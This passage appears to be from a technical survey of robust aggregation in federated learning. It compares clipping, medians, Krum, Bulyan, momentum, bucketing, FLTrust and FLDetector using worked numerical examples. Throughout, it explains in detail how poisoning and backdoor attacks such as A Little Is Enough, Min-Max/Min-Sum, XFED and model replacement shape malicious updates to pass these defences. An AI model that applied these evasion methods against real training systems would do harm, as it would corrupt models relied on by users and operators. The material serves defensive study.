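In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the attack and barely affected ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not stop it. Adding a little random noise to updates clipped at 5 weakened the attack further. Sun and colleagues give no method for choosing the limit or the noise, and the limit that worked was close to the one that failed. Their setting also favoured the defence, because honest devices could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted 7s. A backdoor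 with a trigger that no honest device has seen, such as the white square in the previous section, might still work under a limit of 3.

### The median and the trimmed mean

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the devices' values for a parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the values at each end and averages the rest. In the example, the median is 1.0. The trimmed mean is also 1.0, because dropping one value at each end leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Neither result would change if the attacker sent −2,000 instead of −20.

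The median tolerates any number of attackers below half of the devices, but the trimmed mean tolerates only as many as it drops from each end, so the server has to assume a maximum number of attackers in advance. Suppose two of the five devices are compromised and the values are −20, −20, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The median is 0.9, but a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end keeps one of the −20s and gives −6.03. Both rules need little computation. For $m$ devices and $d$ parameters, finding the medians takes time proportional to $md$ on average, the same as plain averaging.

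Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which they split at random among the machines. The compromised machines relabelled every digit $y$ as $9 - y$ and otherwise trained normally. With two of 40 machines compromised, a simple linear classifier scored 76.8% under plain averaging, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. Without an attack, it scored 88.0% under plain averaging.

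Yin and colleagues trained a convolutional network on ten machines, one of them compromised. Its accuracy was 77.3% with the average, 87.4% with the median and 90.7% with the trimmed mean, compared with 94.3% for the average without an attack. They don't report the median's accuracy without an attack, so it is unclear how much of its 7-point shortfall came from the attacker and how much from the median itself.

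They also worked out how far the trained parameters can end up from the best ones. Suppose each of $m$ devices holds $n$ examples and a share $\alpha$ of the devices is compromised. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of parameters, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}.$$

The first term is the error that attackers can cause even against the best rule, and the second is the ordinary error from limited data. The trimmed mean achieves this rate for the simplest class of loss functions. The median adds a $1/n$ term because the median and mean of the honest values differ when those values are skewed. In the example, the honest values have a median of 1.05 and a mean of 1.075.

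With 1,000 devices, 100 examples on each and 10% of devices compromised, the error term due to attackers is 0.01, the ordinary error is about 0.003, and using the median adds another term of 0.01. Adding more devices reduces only the ordinary error. If the attackers' share of devices stays the same, the harm they can do shrinks only when each device holds more data, and many sensors and phones hold little.

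### The geometric median

A rule that handles each parameter separately can combine values from different devices into an update that resembles none of them. The geometric median treats each update as a single point in a space with one dimension per parameter. It is the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of distances to the updates $w_k$:

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \lVert z - w_k \rVert,$$

where the weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1. The ordinary average minimises the sum of squared distances instead, so an update pulls on it harder the further away it is. With plain distances, every update of the same weight pulls equally hard, however far away it is, and an attacker gains nothing by multiplying its update by ten or a thousand. For a single parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 1.0.

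No general formula gives the answer directly. The Weiszfeld method approaches it by repeated averaging. It starts from a guess $z$, gives each update a new weight, and averages again:

$$z_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sum_k v_k w_k}{\sum_k v_k}, \qquad v_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\max(\nu, \lVert z - w_k \rVert)}.$$

The small constant $\nu$ prevents division by zero. In the example, starting from the plain average, the guesses are −3.14, −0.17, 0.74 and 0.94, and they continue towards 1.0. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) introduced this smoothed version in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* and got good solutions in three to five repetitions.

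Each repetition is a weighted average, so the server can run the method through secure aggregation without seeing any individual update. Three repetitions take three times the communication of plain averaging. The median, the trimmed mean and the rules in the next part need either the individual updates or a much more elaborate cryptographic protocol. An approximate geometric median over groups of devices is also a defence when the radio channel adds the updates together.

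Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so each device calculates its own weight $v_k$, and a compromised device can lie about it. Pillutla and colleagues assume that compromised devices report their weights honestly, and note that no rule built only from secure averages can withstand devices that don't. An attacker who has replaced the training code could probably replace the weight calculation too. Pillutla and colleagues suggest running this calculation in a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor. A server with access to the individual updates can avoid the problem by calculating the weights itself.

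The geometric median tolerates attackers with less than half of the total weight, but its protection weakens well before that. If attackers hold a share $\theta$ of the weight, the result can lie at most

$$\frac{2(1-\theta)}{1-2\theta}$$

times as far from the ideal model as the worst honest update does. That factor is 2.7 at 20%, 6 at 40% and 11 at 45%. The limit also applies to weight rather than to the number of devices. A device that claims 91% of the data, as in the first section's example, would control the result alone.

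### Krum and Bulyan

Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one device's update and discards the others. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $m$ devices are compromised. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $m - f - 2$ nearest other updates, then keeps the update with the lowest total.

With five devices and one assumed attacker, each update is scored against its two nearest neighbours:

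| Update | Nearest two | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1.3 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.13 |
| −20 | 0.9 and 1.0 | 877.81 |

Krum therefore returns 1.0. It counts only the distances to near neighbours, which prevents a simple form of collusion. Suppose three honest devices send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, one attacker sends −20, and another sends −4.25, the average of all five values. A rule that counted every distance would choose −4.25, because the average always has the smallest total squared distance to all the points.

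Blanchard and colleagues' proof requires $2f + 2 < m$, which is slightly stricter than requiring an honest majority. Krum compares every pair of updates, which takes time proportional to $m^2(d + \log m)$. With 100 devices and a model of ten million parameters, Krum computes about 50 billion squared differences, while a median processes one billion numbers. A data-centre server can do this easily, but a small edge server might not manage it every round.

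Krum can miss a large change to a single parameter in a large model because it compares updates only by their total distance. Suppose a model has a million parameters and honest updates typically vary by 0.01 in each. Two honest updates are then about 14 apart. An attacker that sends the average honest update with one parameter moved by 10, a thousand times the normal variation, is also about 14 from each honest update, so its Krum score looks normal. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) proposed Bulyan to address this weakness.

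Bulyan has two steps, described in an appendix to *FedGraM* (2025). The server first selects $m - 2f$ updates by running Krum or a similar rule repeatedly, setting aside the chosen update each time. Then, for each parameter, it averages the $m - 4f$ selected values closest to their median. The second step discards an extreme value in a single parameter even if the update containing it passed the first step.

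Bulyan needs at least $4f + 3$ devices, so the five in the example are too few for even one attacker. Suppose two more honest devices join and send 0.8 and 1.2. Bulyan first selects five updates. Even if it selected −20 along with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median would be 1.0, and averaging the three values closest to it would also give 1.0. Bulyan's running time grows as $m^2 d$.

In the table below, the third column gives the largest number of attackers that each rule tolerates among 20 equally weighted devices.

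| Rule | Result in the example | Attackers tolerated among 20 | What the server must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −3.14 | 0 | Nothing |
| Norm clipping | 0.46 | No fixed limit; harm grows with each | Maximum length (here 2) |
| Median | 1.0 | 9 | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 1.0 | As many as it drops at each end, up to 9 | Share to drop |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 9 | Number of repetitions |
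| Krum | 1.0 | 8 | Assumed number of attackers |
| Bulyan | Needs seven devices | 4 | Assumed number of attackers |

### What the guarantees assume

The limits on the number of attackers apply to the devices in each round, not to the whole population. If 20% of a large population is compromised and the server picks ten devices at random, at least five of the ten are compromised in about 3% of rounds, which is enough to defeat the median. The number of attackers exceeds Krum's limit of three in 12% of rounds and Bulyan's limit of one in 62%. A trimmed mean that drops 20% of the values at each end, equal to the attackers' share of the population, tolerates two attackers, but the server picks more than two in 32% of rounds.

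Malicious devices exceed a rule's limit much less often when rounds are larger. With 100 devices per round, they almost never exceed the limits of the median and Krum, and they exceed Bulyan's in about 13% of rounds. An attacker may not exploit every such round, but model replacement can succeed in a single round.

The proofs also require honest updates to agree closely. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the update Krum selects points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the true gradient. This holds only if the gradient is longer than the typical error of one honest update multiplied by a factor that depends on $m$ and $f$. By their formula, the factor is 6 for ten devices with two attackers, and about 36 for 100 devices with 20 attackers. As training nears its end, the gradient shrinks and the condition fails, so they prove only that the model reaches a region where the loss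 is nearly flat. Model replacement also works best near the end of training.

Yin and colleagues' guarantee for the median also requires many times more devices than parameters. It therefore doesn't cover their own test, which trained a linear digit classifier with several thousand parameters on 40 machines. The median still worked in that test, which suggests that the requirement is stricter than necessary, at least against mild attacks. Their guarantee for the trimmed mean has no such requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

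Both rules also scale poorly in other analyses. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) describes them as simple, fast and good in low dimensions, but not optimal in high ones. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) reports that, under weaker assumptions about the honest gradients, their worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a factor of 1,000 for a million parameters. The rule proposed in that paper avoids this growth.

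All of these convergence proofs assume that honest devices draw their data from the same distribution. This assumption is often false in edge networks, and heterogeneous data weaken robust aggregation, as Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note. Pillutla and colleagues' proof also covers only least-squares problems, which are much simpler than training a neural network. The proofs for Krum and for Yin and colleagues' main methods cover single gradients, whereas devices in federated learning usually send the result of many local steps.

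Even when every assumption holds, a model can converge on its main task and still contain a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum strengthened their attack, because when Krum selects the attacker's update, no honest updates dilute it. Other attackers keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, as in *A Little Is Enough* (2019).

### The cost when nobody attacks

A server has to apply its rule in every round, including the many in which every device is honest. Krum keeps only one update, so it does not average out the devices' random errors. With 100 similar devices, its random error is roughly ten times that of the average. Blanchard and colleagues suggest repeating the selection and averaging several updates, which recovers some of the lost precision. The median loses less precision than Krum. When honest values follow a bell curve, it needs about 57% more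 devices to be as precise as the average.

Bulyan discards a lot of information when the server sets it to tolerate as many attackers as possible. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, 39 machines trained with protection against nine attackers, the most Bulyan can tolerate with that many machines. At this setting, it averages only three of the 39 values for each parameter. With no attacker present, training was slower than with plain averaging unless each machine used large enough batches of data. Larger batches make honest gradients less noisy, but a device with a few dozen examples can't provide large batches.

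The loss is more serious when a device's update is unusual because its data are rare. Suppose one vehicle in ten drives on snow, and one parameter matters only for recognising snow-covered roads. Nine vehicles send 0 for that parameter and the tenth sends 1.0. The average is 0.1, so the model slowly learns about snow. The median and a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end are both 0, and Krum will probably select one of the nine. If this happens every round, the model never learns from the tenth vehicle. Clipping loses less, because it shortens an unusually large update but keeps its direction.

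Researchers disagree about how large this loss is in practice. Bagdasaryan and colleagues state that coordinate-wise and geometric medians greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models on heterogeneous data. Pillutla and colleagues, however, found that with little or no corruption, the geometric median matched plain averaging after the same number of rounds, and its only disadvantage was that it required three times as much communication. They trained on handwriting split by writer across 1,000 devices and on Shakespeare's plays split by character across 628.

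When attackers set their updates to reverse the average, plain averaging failed in nearly every test, but the geometric median still converged. Against corrupted data, the geometric median beat plain averaging only for a linear model, and the two rules performed about equally well for the two neural networks.

The results on honest data may differ because the data vary in different ways. People's handwriting differs, but most writers use many of the same letters and digits, so every device's data can help the model learn common characters. Updates would differ much more between devices that each held only a few classes. The geometric median also has an advantage over the coordinate-wise median in large models. If all the honest updates lie about equally far from their centre, the Weiszfeld method gives them nearly equal weights, and the result is close to the plain average.

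The rules are hard to rank from published results because, as Raj P V and colleagues observe, studies of robust federated learning use different datasets, data splits, attacks and measures of success. For example, Yin and colleagues' 87.2% for the median and Sun and colleagues' success with clipping come from different attacks with different goals. When devices hold similar data, the median or the geometric median is a reasonable default, since neither requires an estimate of the number of attackers. When a few devices hold data that no others have, clipping is less likely to erase their contributions, but it lets more of an attack through.

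## Attacks designed to pass robust aggregation

Robust aggregation can only discard updates that fall outside the normal spread of honest updates. An attacker who stays within that spread and pushes in the same direction every round can still do a lot of harm. In the five-device example, an attacker who replaces −20 with a plausible number can place the median anywhere from 1.0 to 1.1. This error is small for one parameter, but the attacker can make it in every parameter at once.

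In the earlier example of a model with a million parameters, the honest values of each parameter have a standard deviation of 0.01, so an honest update is about 10 from the mean update (√1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10). If an attacker sends the mean with every parameter shifted by half a standard deviation, the harmful update is only 5 from the mean. It is also about 11.2 from each honest update, while two honest updates are about 14.1 apart, so Krum would select it.

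The shift does harm when it is large compared with the mean honest update. If honest devices would raise a parameter by 0.002 on average and the attacker's shift is −0.005, the attacker's update lowers it by 0.003.

### Shifting every parameter a little

*A Little Is Enough*, by Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, describes an attack in which the compromised devices first train honestly and pool their results to estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each parameter $j$. They then all send $\mu_j + z\sigma_j$, where $z$ sets how far the values are shifted from the mean. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest devices' updates or the aggregation rule, but the estimates are accurate only if the compromised devices' data resemble the other devices' data.

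The multiplier $z$ must be small enough that some honest values lie further from the mean than the malicious ones. With 24 of 50 devices compromised, the attacker needs two such honest values to control the median. The 2019 preprint sets $z$ at 1.75, which is too high because its formula counts all 50 devices as honest. The chance that two or more of the 26 honest devices have values beyond 1.75 standard deviations is only about 28%. Counting only those 26 devices in the formula lowers $z$ to 1.43 and raises the chance to about 60%.

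The experiments used smaller shifts. In one, 51 devices trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With about 20% of devices compromised and $z = 1$, the model lost 66% of that accuracy under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under a trimmed mean and only 28% under plain averaging.

The defences did worse than no defence because they discarded honest updates and kept harmful ones. If honest values follow a bell curve and ten of 51 devices submit values one standard deviation from the honest mean, the plain average shifts by 0.2 standard deviations. The trimmed mean in this test averages the 31 values closest to the median, which include all ten malicious values, so it shifts by about 0.5 standard deviations. Krum selects a malicious update and shifts by the full standard deviation. Plain averaging is still vulnerable to model replacement, so an attacker who doesn't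 know which aggregation rule is in use can assign one device to model replacement and the rest to this attack.

The same limits can hide a backdoor. The attacker trains on images containing a trigger, penalises distance from the honest mean, and then clips every parameter to within 0.2 standard deviations of that mean. Baruch and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 12 of 51 devices compromised, using a bright square in the corner of the image as the trigger. The backdoor worked 81% of the time under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but 7% under plain averaging. Ordinary accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points under the three robust rules.

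### Searching for the most harmful update that passes

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, treated the attack as an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker works out which way the shared model would move without an attack, then looks for updates that, after aggregation, move it as far as possible in the opposite direction. The strongest version, which Fang and colleagues regard as an upper limit on the threat, requires the data and models of every device. A weaker version uses only the data and models on the compromised devices.

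Against Krum, the attack raised a digit classifier's error rate from 11% to 75%. This result is consistent with the proofs behind the robust rules. As Fang and colleagues point out, those proofs leave out constants, and a guarantee of the form "at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{n}$" allows a useless model if the constant is large.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, simplified the search. Their attacker starts from the average $\bar u$ of the honest updates it knows, fixes a harmful direction $p$, such as the reverse of that average, and sends

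$$u = \bar u + \gamma p$$

with the largest $\gamma$ that will pass. An attacker who knows the rule can tailor $\gamma$ to it. For one who doesn't, they propose two general limits. Min-Max requires $u$ to be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert u - u_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert.$$

Min-Sum adds up the squared distances from the malicious update $u$ to all the honest updates and requires this total to be no larger than the highest total for any honest update.

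In the million-parameter example, Min-Max allows a shift of about 10, or one standard deviation in every parameter. Min-Sum allows about 9.5 if the attacker knows ten honest updates, and closer to 10 if the attacker knows more. One honest device with unusual data raises both limits, so these attacks can make larger shifts in networks where data differs between devices.

On CIFAR-10, when the attacker could not see honest devices' updates, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by 11.8 points and *A Little Is Enough* reduced it by 30.0. The new attacks reduced it by 44.5 points without knowledge of the aggregation rule and 45.6 with it, so keeping the rule secret would have helped very little. Fang and colleagues found that an attack built for one rule also worked against others to varying degrees, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say Fang and colleagues' attack has no noticeable effect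 unless the attacker knows the rule.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, divide-and-conquer (DnC). The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes a fixed share of the updates, choosing those furthest along that direction. This works because a shift that is small in each parameter can be large overall. If each of a million parameters has a standard deviation of 0.01, shifting them all by half a standard deviation moves the update a distance of 5, while independent honest noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01 along any single direction. On CIFAR-10, DnC reduced the largest accuracy loss from 36.8 points under earlier rules to 6.1, even against an attack designed for DnC. That test used identically distributed data. When data are heterogeneous, the direction of greatest variation may only separate devices with different data.

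### Compromised devices that don't coordinate

All these attacks become stronger when compromised devices pool what they know. XFED, the 2026 attack by Mouri and colleagues, does without any communication between them. Each device trains honestly to get parameters $\phi^b$, then sends

$$\phi^m = \phi^b - \mu\,\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}.$$

This shrinks the whole model towards zero and, if $\mu$ exceeds the model's length, reverses every sign. The devices push in nearly the same direction without coordinating because they all start the round from the same model. A second version moves every parameter by the same amount, in the direction opposite to its sign.

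The attacker also has to choose $\mu$ without seeing any honest updates. Each device records how the shared model changes from round to round. For every parameter, it computes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, then sets $\mu$ to the length of the resulting vector. These changes are meant to indicate how large an update the server accepts. An average of many devices' updates is usually smaller than any single update, so the estimate is probably conservative.

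The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a CIFAR-10 model lost to each attack when 10 of 50 devices were compromised. FLTrust is a defence in which the server trains on its own small trusted dataset and filters out updates that deviate from the direction of the resulting update. In the older attacks, the attacker had access to all the compromised devices' updates, and in Fang and colleagues' attack, the attacker also knew the aggregation rule.

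| Rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Fang and colleagues | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.5% | 76.5 | 72.2 | 38.9 | 22.1 | 23.6 |
| Median | 82.4% | 26.1 | 34.6 | 18.8 | 20.5 | 19.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4% | 51.2 | 52.4 | 38.6 | 16.0 | 17.2 |
| Multi-Krum (averages several updates) | 81.6% | 21.9 | 12.6 | 22.4 | 20.6 | 18.2 |
| FLAME | 84.3% | 67.5 | Not tested | 62.2 | 28.4 | 28.2 |
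| FLTrust | 80.2% | 8.8 | Not tested | 8.7 | 7.7 | 6.9 |

XFED did about as well as attacks that use far more information. The median and Multi-Krum held up much better than the newer FLAME. Mouri and colleagues say that XFED beats all other attacks in almost every case, which overstates results like those for the median. Some of their comparisons are also doubtful, because several losses for Min-Max, *A Little Is Enough* and Fang and colleagues' attack are identical to two decimal places in the Fashion-MNIST results and in another experiment. This looks like a copying error.

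FLTrust was the only defence that remained effective throughout, but it needs trusted data that represent the task. In a test on shopping records, accuracy fell from 73.9% to 61.9% when the server's dataset was strongly biased towards some classes.

### Small biases over many rounds

An aggregation rule can limit the harm in each round and still let an attacker ruin the model, because a constant bias accumulates over rounds, while honest errors vary in direction and largely cancel out. The model keeps moving in the attacker's direction until the honest gradients grow large enough to offset the bias. It moves further when the loss is flatter.

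Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that no rule without memory can avoid this. If a share $\delta$ of devices is compromised, honest gradients have variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss has curvature $\mu$ (a different $\mu$ from XFED's), there are training problems on which the final loss exceeds the best possible by at least an amount proportional to

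$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

The result covers the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. A server that doesn't track who sent what receives only an unlabelled set of values each round. A set that contains harmful values can look exactly like an honest set from a slightly different problem with a different best model, and more rounds don't help the server distinguish them. The proof requires at least 32 attackers for 1,000 rounds, though the attacks in the experiments worked with five.

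An attack has to keep the same direction across rounds for its effects to build up. *PoisonedFL* (2024) criticises earlier attacks for coordinating devices within a round but not across rounds. An attacker who always opposes the latest honest direction may partly undo their earlier work when that direction changes. In Mouri and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, PoisonedFL did more damage to the median than any other attack, at 38.2 points.

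Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy is to have each device average its gradients over time, a method called momentum. In round $t$, a device with gradient $g_t$ sends

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\,m_{t-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, the random noise in honest updates eventually shrinks to about 23% of its original size. In the million-parameter example, honest updates would lie about 2.3 from their mean instead of 10. The attacker's constant shift of 5 would not shrink, so it would stand out. To hide again, the attacker would have to reduce its shift by a similar proportion.

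They combine momentum with centred clipping, which limits how far each update can lie from the previous round's result instead of from zero. Starting from that result $v$, the server computes

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the update from device $i$, $n$ the number of devices and $\tau$ the maximum distance. In the five-device example, suppose the last result was 1.0 and $\tau$ is 0.5. The honest values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 count in full, the attacker's −20 counts as 0.5, and the result is 0.96. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 2 gave 0.46. One pass is usually enough, and the method is compatible with secure aggregation.

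Karimireddy and colleagues tested the aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 devices. Five devices were compromised in most tests, and eleven in one. Momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases, and against the attack from *A Little Is Enough* it performed nearly as well as attack-free training.

Their proof is much weaker than these results. It applies only when at most 10% of devices are compromised, and at 10% it allows a squared error 400 times the typical squared distance between two honest updates. Using the update from a randomly chosen honest device would give a squared error of about half that squared distance. They say they didn't try to tighten the constants.

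Momentum also requires the same devices to take part round after round. This is realistic in a small network of base stations, but in a very large population most phones have no history to average. Karimireddy and colleagues note that if the set of compromised devices can change every round, their lower bound applies to every method, even those with memory.

### When honest devices hold different data

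Momentum removes the random noise within each device's updates, but not the lasting differences between devices with different data. In the earlier example of ten vehicles, nine send 0 for a parameter that matters only on snow and the tenth sends 1.0. The correct average is 0.1 if the tenth is honest and 0 if it is compromised. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any value it chooses will be off by at least 0.05 in one of the two cases.

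*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned this reasoning into a general lower bound. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared distance between an honest device's gradient and the average honest gradient. For any training method, there are problems on which the squared length of the gradient at the final model is at least proportional to $\delta\zeta^2$, however long training lasts, whereas at an optimum it would be zero.

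The mimic attack exploits differences between honest devices' data. All the compromised devices copy the update of one honest device, which gives that device's data too much influence. A server might notice exact copies, but the attacker could add a little noise to them, or train honestly on similar data instead of copying.

Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates at random, averages them in small groups and passes the group averages to the robust rule. Averaging updates in pairs halves their variance and makes the rule less likely to ignore the same devices every time. The table shows accuracy under the mimic attack for 25 devices, five of them compromised. The training data were handwritten digits, sorted so that each honest device held examples of only one or a few digits.

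| Rule | Without bucketing | Buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Even without an attack, bucketing raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% on a dataset in which some digits were much rarer than others and different devices held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.7%.

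But one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket. If five of 25 devices are compromised and each lands in a different pair, they corrupt five of 13 buckets, which raises their share from 20% to 38%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random shuffling isn't guaranteed to reduce the differences in any given round, and that attackers have their best opportunities in the rounds when it doesn't. It reports smaller errors with NNM, which averages each update with its nearest neighbours. Bucketing also doesn't keep very rare data from being lost. If the ten vehicles are paired, the tenth vehicle's 1.0 becomes 0.5 in one bucket out of five, and the median is still 0.

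The lower bound has an exception for models large enough to fit every honest device's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink towards zero at the same solution, so an attacker who keeps sending larger ones stands out. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this the usual situation in deep learning, but it is less certain for the small models that fit on sensors. Their proof also requires honest gradients to be very similar throughout training. If 10% of devices are compromised, the constant proved for centred clipping allows a typical honest gradient to differ from the average by only about 0.6% of the average's length.

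### Does robustness conflict with learning?

Raynal and Troncoso argue in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2024; published at the 2025 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy) that the problem lies in robust aggregation as a whole, not in particular rules. They divide nearly all robust rules into those that measure an update's distance from a reference and those that test how the model behaves with the update.

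A participant that still has something to learn from others can't choose a reference and a cut-off distance that perfectly separate harmless updates from harmful ones. If it could, it would know where the good updates lie and could search for one without their help. Some harmful updates will therefore pass the filter, and an attacker can send one in every round until they add up to the change it wants. A shorter cut-off distance slows the attacker but also slows honest learning.

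A participant can test how an update behaves only on the data it has. If that data represents the task well, the participant could train a good model from it alone. If it doesn't, the participant will misjudge updates that concern the parts of the task its data doesn't cover.

Both arguments show that no filter is perfect, but most of the rules above guarantee only a limit on the error. The claim that small harmful steps add up also leaves out the honest devices' response. If two of 20 devices are compromised and each update is limited to length $\tau$, the attackers can move the average by at most $0.1\tau$ per round, while the 18 honest devices can move it by up to $0.9\tau$ if they agree. The attackers outweigh the honest devices when the honest updates mostly cancel out, as they do near the end of training or when the devices' data are very different.

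Raynal and Troncoso's results on handwritten digits fit this account. Two of their 20 participants were compromised and used an attack that tries to cancel all the other updates and replace the model with zeros. The attackers must know the other participants' updates or estimate them from earlier rounds. With heterogeneous data, the model learned nothing under any of three distance-based rules. With identically distributed data, the model learned and the attack progressed more slowly. Raynal and Troncoso expect the attack to succeed eventually in that case too, but they extrapolate from 50 rounds.

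In experiments on a network without a server, raising the clipping limit sped up learning but weakened protection against the attacker. With a limit of 0.5, honest participants learned nothing in 50 rounds, even without an attack. With a limit of 5, they learned quickly, but the attacker gained almost complete control within 50 rounds. Setting the limit automatically from the spread of the updates did not solve this, because attackers could nearly triple the limit by sending updates that increased the spread.

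Two further tests used medical and driving data. With two of ten participants compromised, a diabetes model had an error rate of 32%, equal to the best result in the study it was based on, but it predicted "no diabetes" for everyone. The steering models produced angles that were zero or far too small. Raynal and Troncoso compare these models with published results and report no attack-free runs. They also trained the steering models for 300 epochs instead of the original 3,000. Some of the failure may therefore come from the training setup.

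The argument about behaviour is weakest where checking an update takes less data than training a model. A thousand labelled images are enough to measure a classifier's accuracy to within about 3 points, but too few to train a good one for most tasks. FLTrust relies on a similar advantage, and its results against XFED suggest that a little trusted data can prevent most general damage. Raynal and Troncoso found that a participant with 10% of the digit data accepted about a third of harmful updates. But all participants in that test were honest, and any update that made the model worse on the full dataset, by the rule's own measure, counted as harmful, so many of the mistakes may have done little harm.

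A participant can't detect a backdoor by measuring accuracy on its own test data, however many examples it has, because those data won't contain a trigger that only the attacker knows.

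## Detecting compromised devices from the models they send

Robust aggregation limits the effect of bad updates without identifying the devices that sent them. A server that can see individual updates can also assess each device, then exclude those that appear compromised or reduce their weight. It needs a reference to compare the updates with, and the choice of reference determines what an attacker must imitate to avoid detection.

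### Comparing updates with clean training

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the server a small clean dataset, by default 100 examples. In each round, the server trains the current model on these examples, as a device would, to get its own update $g_0$. It then scores each device's update $g_i$ by the cosine of the angle between the two updates. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The server sets negative scores to zero, rescales every update to the length of its own, and takes an average weighted by score:

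$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i, \qquad s_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i, g_0)).$$

Suppose the server's own update is (1, 0) and two honest devices send (1.6, 1.2) and (0.8, −0.6). Both score 0.8, and after rescaling they average to (0.8, 0). A compromised device that sends (−10, 0) scores zero and has no effect. If it sends (6, 8) instead, it scores 0.6, its update shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), and the average becomes (0.75, 0.22), which still points mostly in the direction of the server's update but no longer matches it.

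Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets with 20% of devices compromised. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust's error rate was 18% without an attack, compared with 16% for plain averaging. Fang and colleagues' attack on the trimmed mean raised the error rate to 81% under plain averaging and 75% under the median, but only to 20% under FLTrust. A backdoor inserted by model replacement worked 100% of the time under plain averaging, 96% under the median and 2% under FLTrust.

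They also designed an attack specifically for FLTrust, assuming that the attacker knows every update. It starts from Fang and colleagues' attack and tries random changes to make it more harmful. In all six tests, FLTrust's error rate was the same under both attacks to the nearest percentage point, so the random changes seem not to have made the attack more harmful, though a better search might.

Such a search could exploit the fact that random errors lower the scores of honest updates. In the earlier example with a million parameters, these errors put each honest update about 10 from the mean. Suppose the mean update has length 2 and the server's own update is as noisy as a device's. An honest update scores only about 0.04. An attacker who knows the mean can add a shift of length 5 at right angles to it and send the result. This update scores about 0.07 because it contains no random error,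 so FLTrust gives it nearly twice the weight of an honest one. If 10% of devices send this update, the model moves about 70% as far in the direction of the shift as in the direction of the mean.

Cao and colleagues prove a limit on FLTrust's error that holds for any number of compromised devices. But the limit grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to clean examples, so it guarantees little for a model with a million parameters and a server with 100 clean examples.

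### Checking each device against its own history

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, do without clean data. Their method relies on an honest device's update changing predictably as the shared model changes. If device $i$ sent the gradient $g_i^{t-1}$ in the last round, and the model has since moved from $w_{t-1}$ to $w_t$, the server predicts

$$\hat g_i^{\,t} = g_i^{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

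where $H$ describes how quickly gradients change as the parameters change. The server estimates $H$ from the last ten rounds and uses the same estimate for every device.

Suppose a model has one parameter, $H$ is 2, and an honest device's last gradient was 1.0. The server then lowers the parameter by 0.1 and predicts a gradient of 0.8, which is about what the device sends. A compromised device that reverses its gradients sent −1.0 last time, so the server predicts −1.2. The device sends −0.8, so the prediction is wrong by 0.4.

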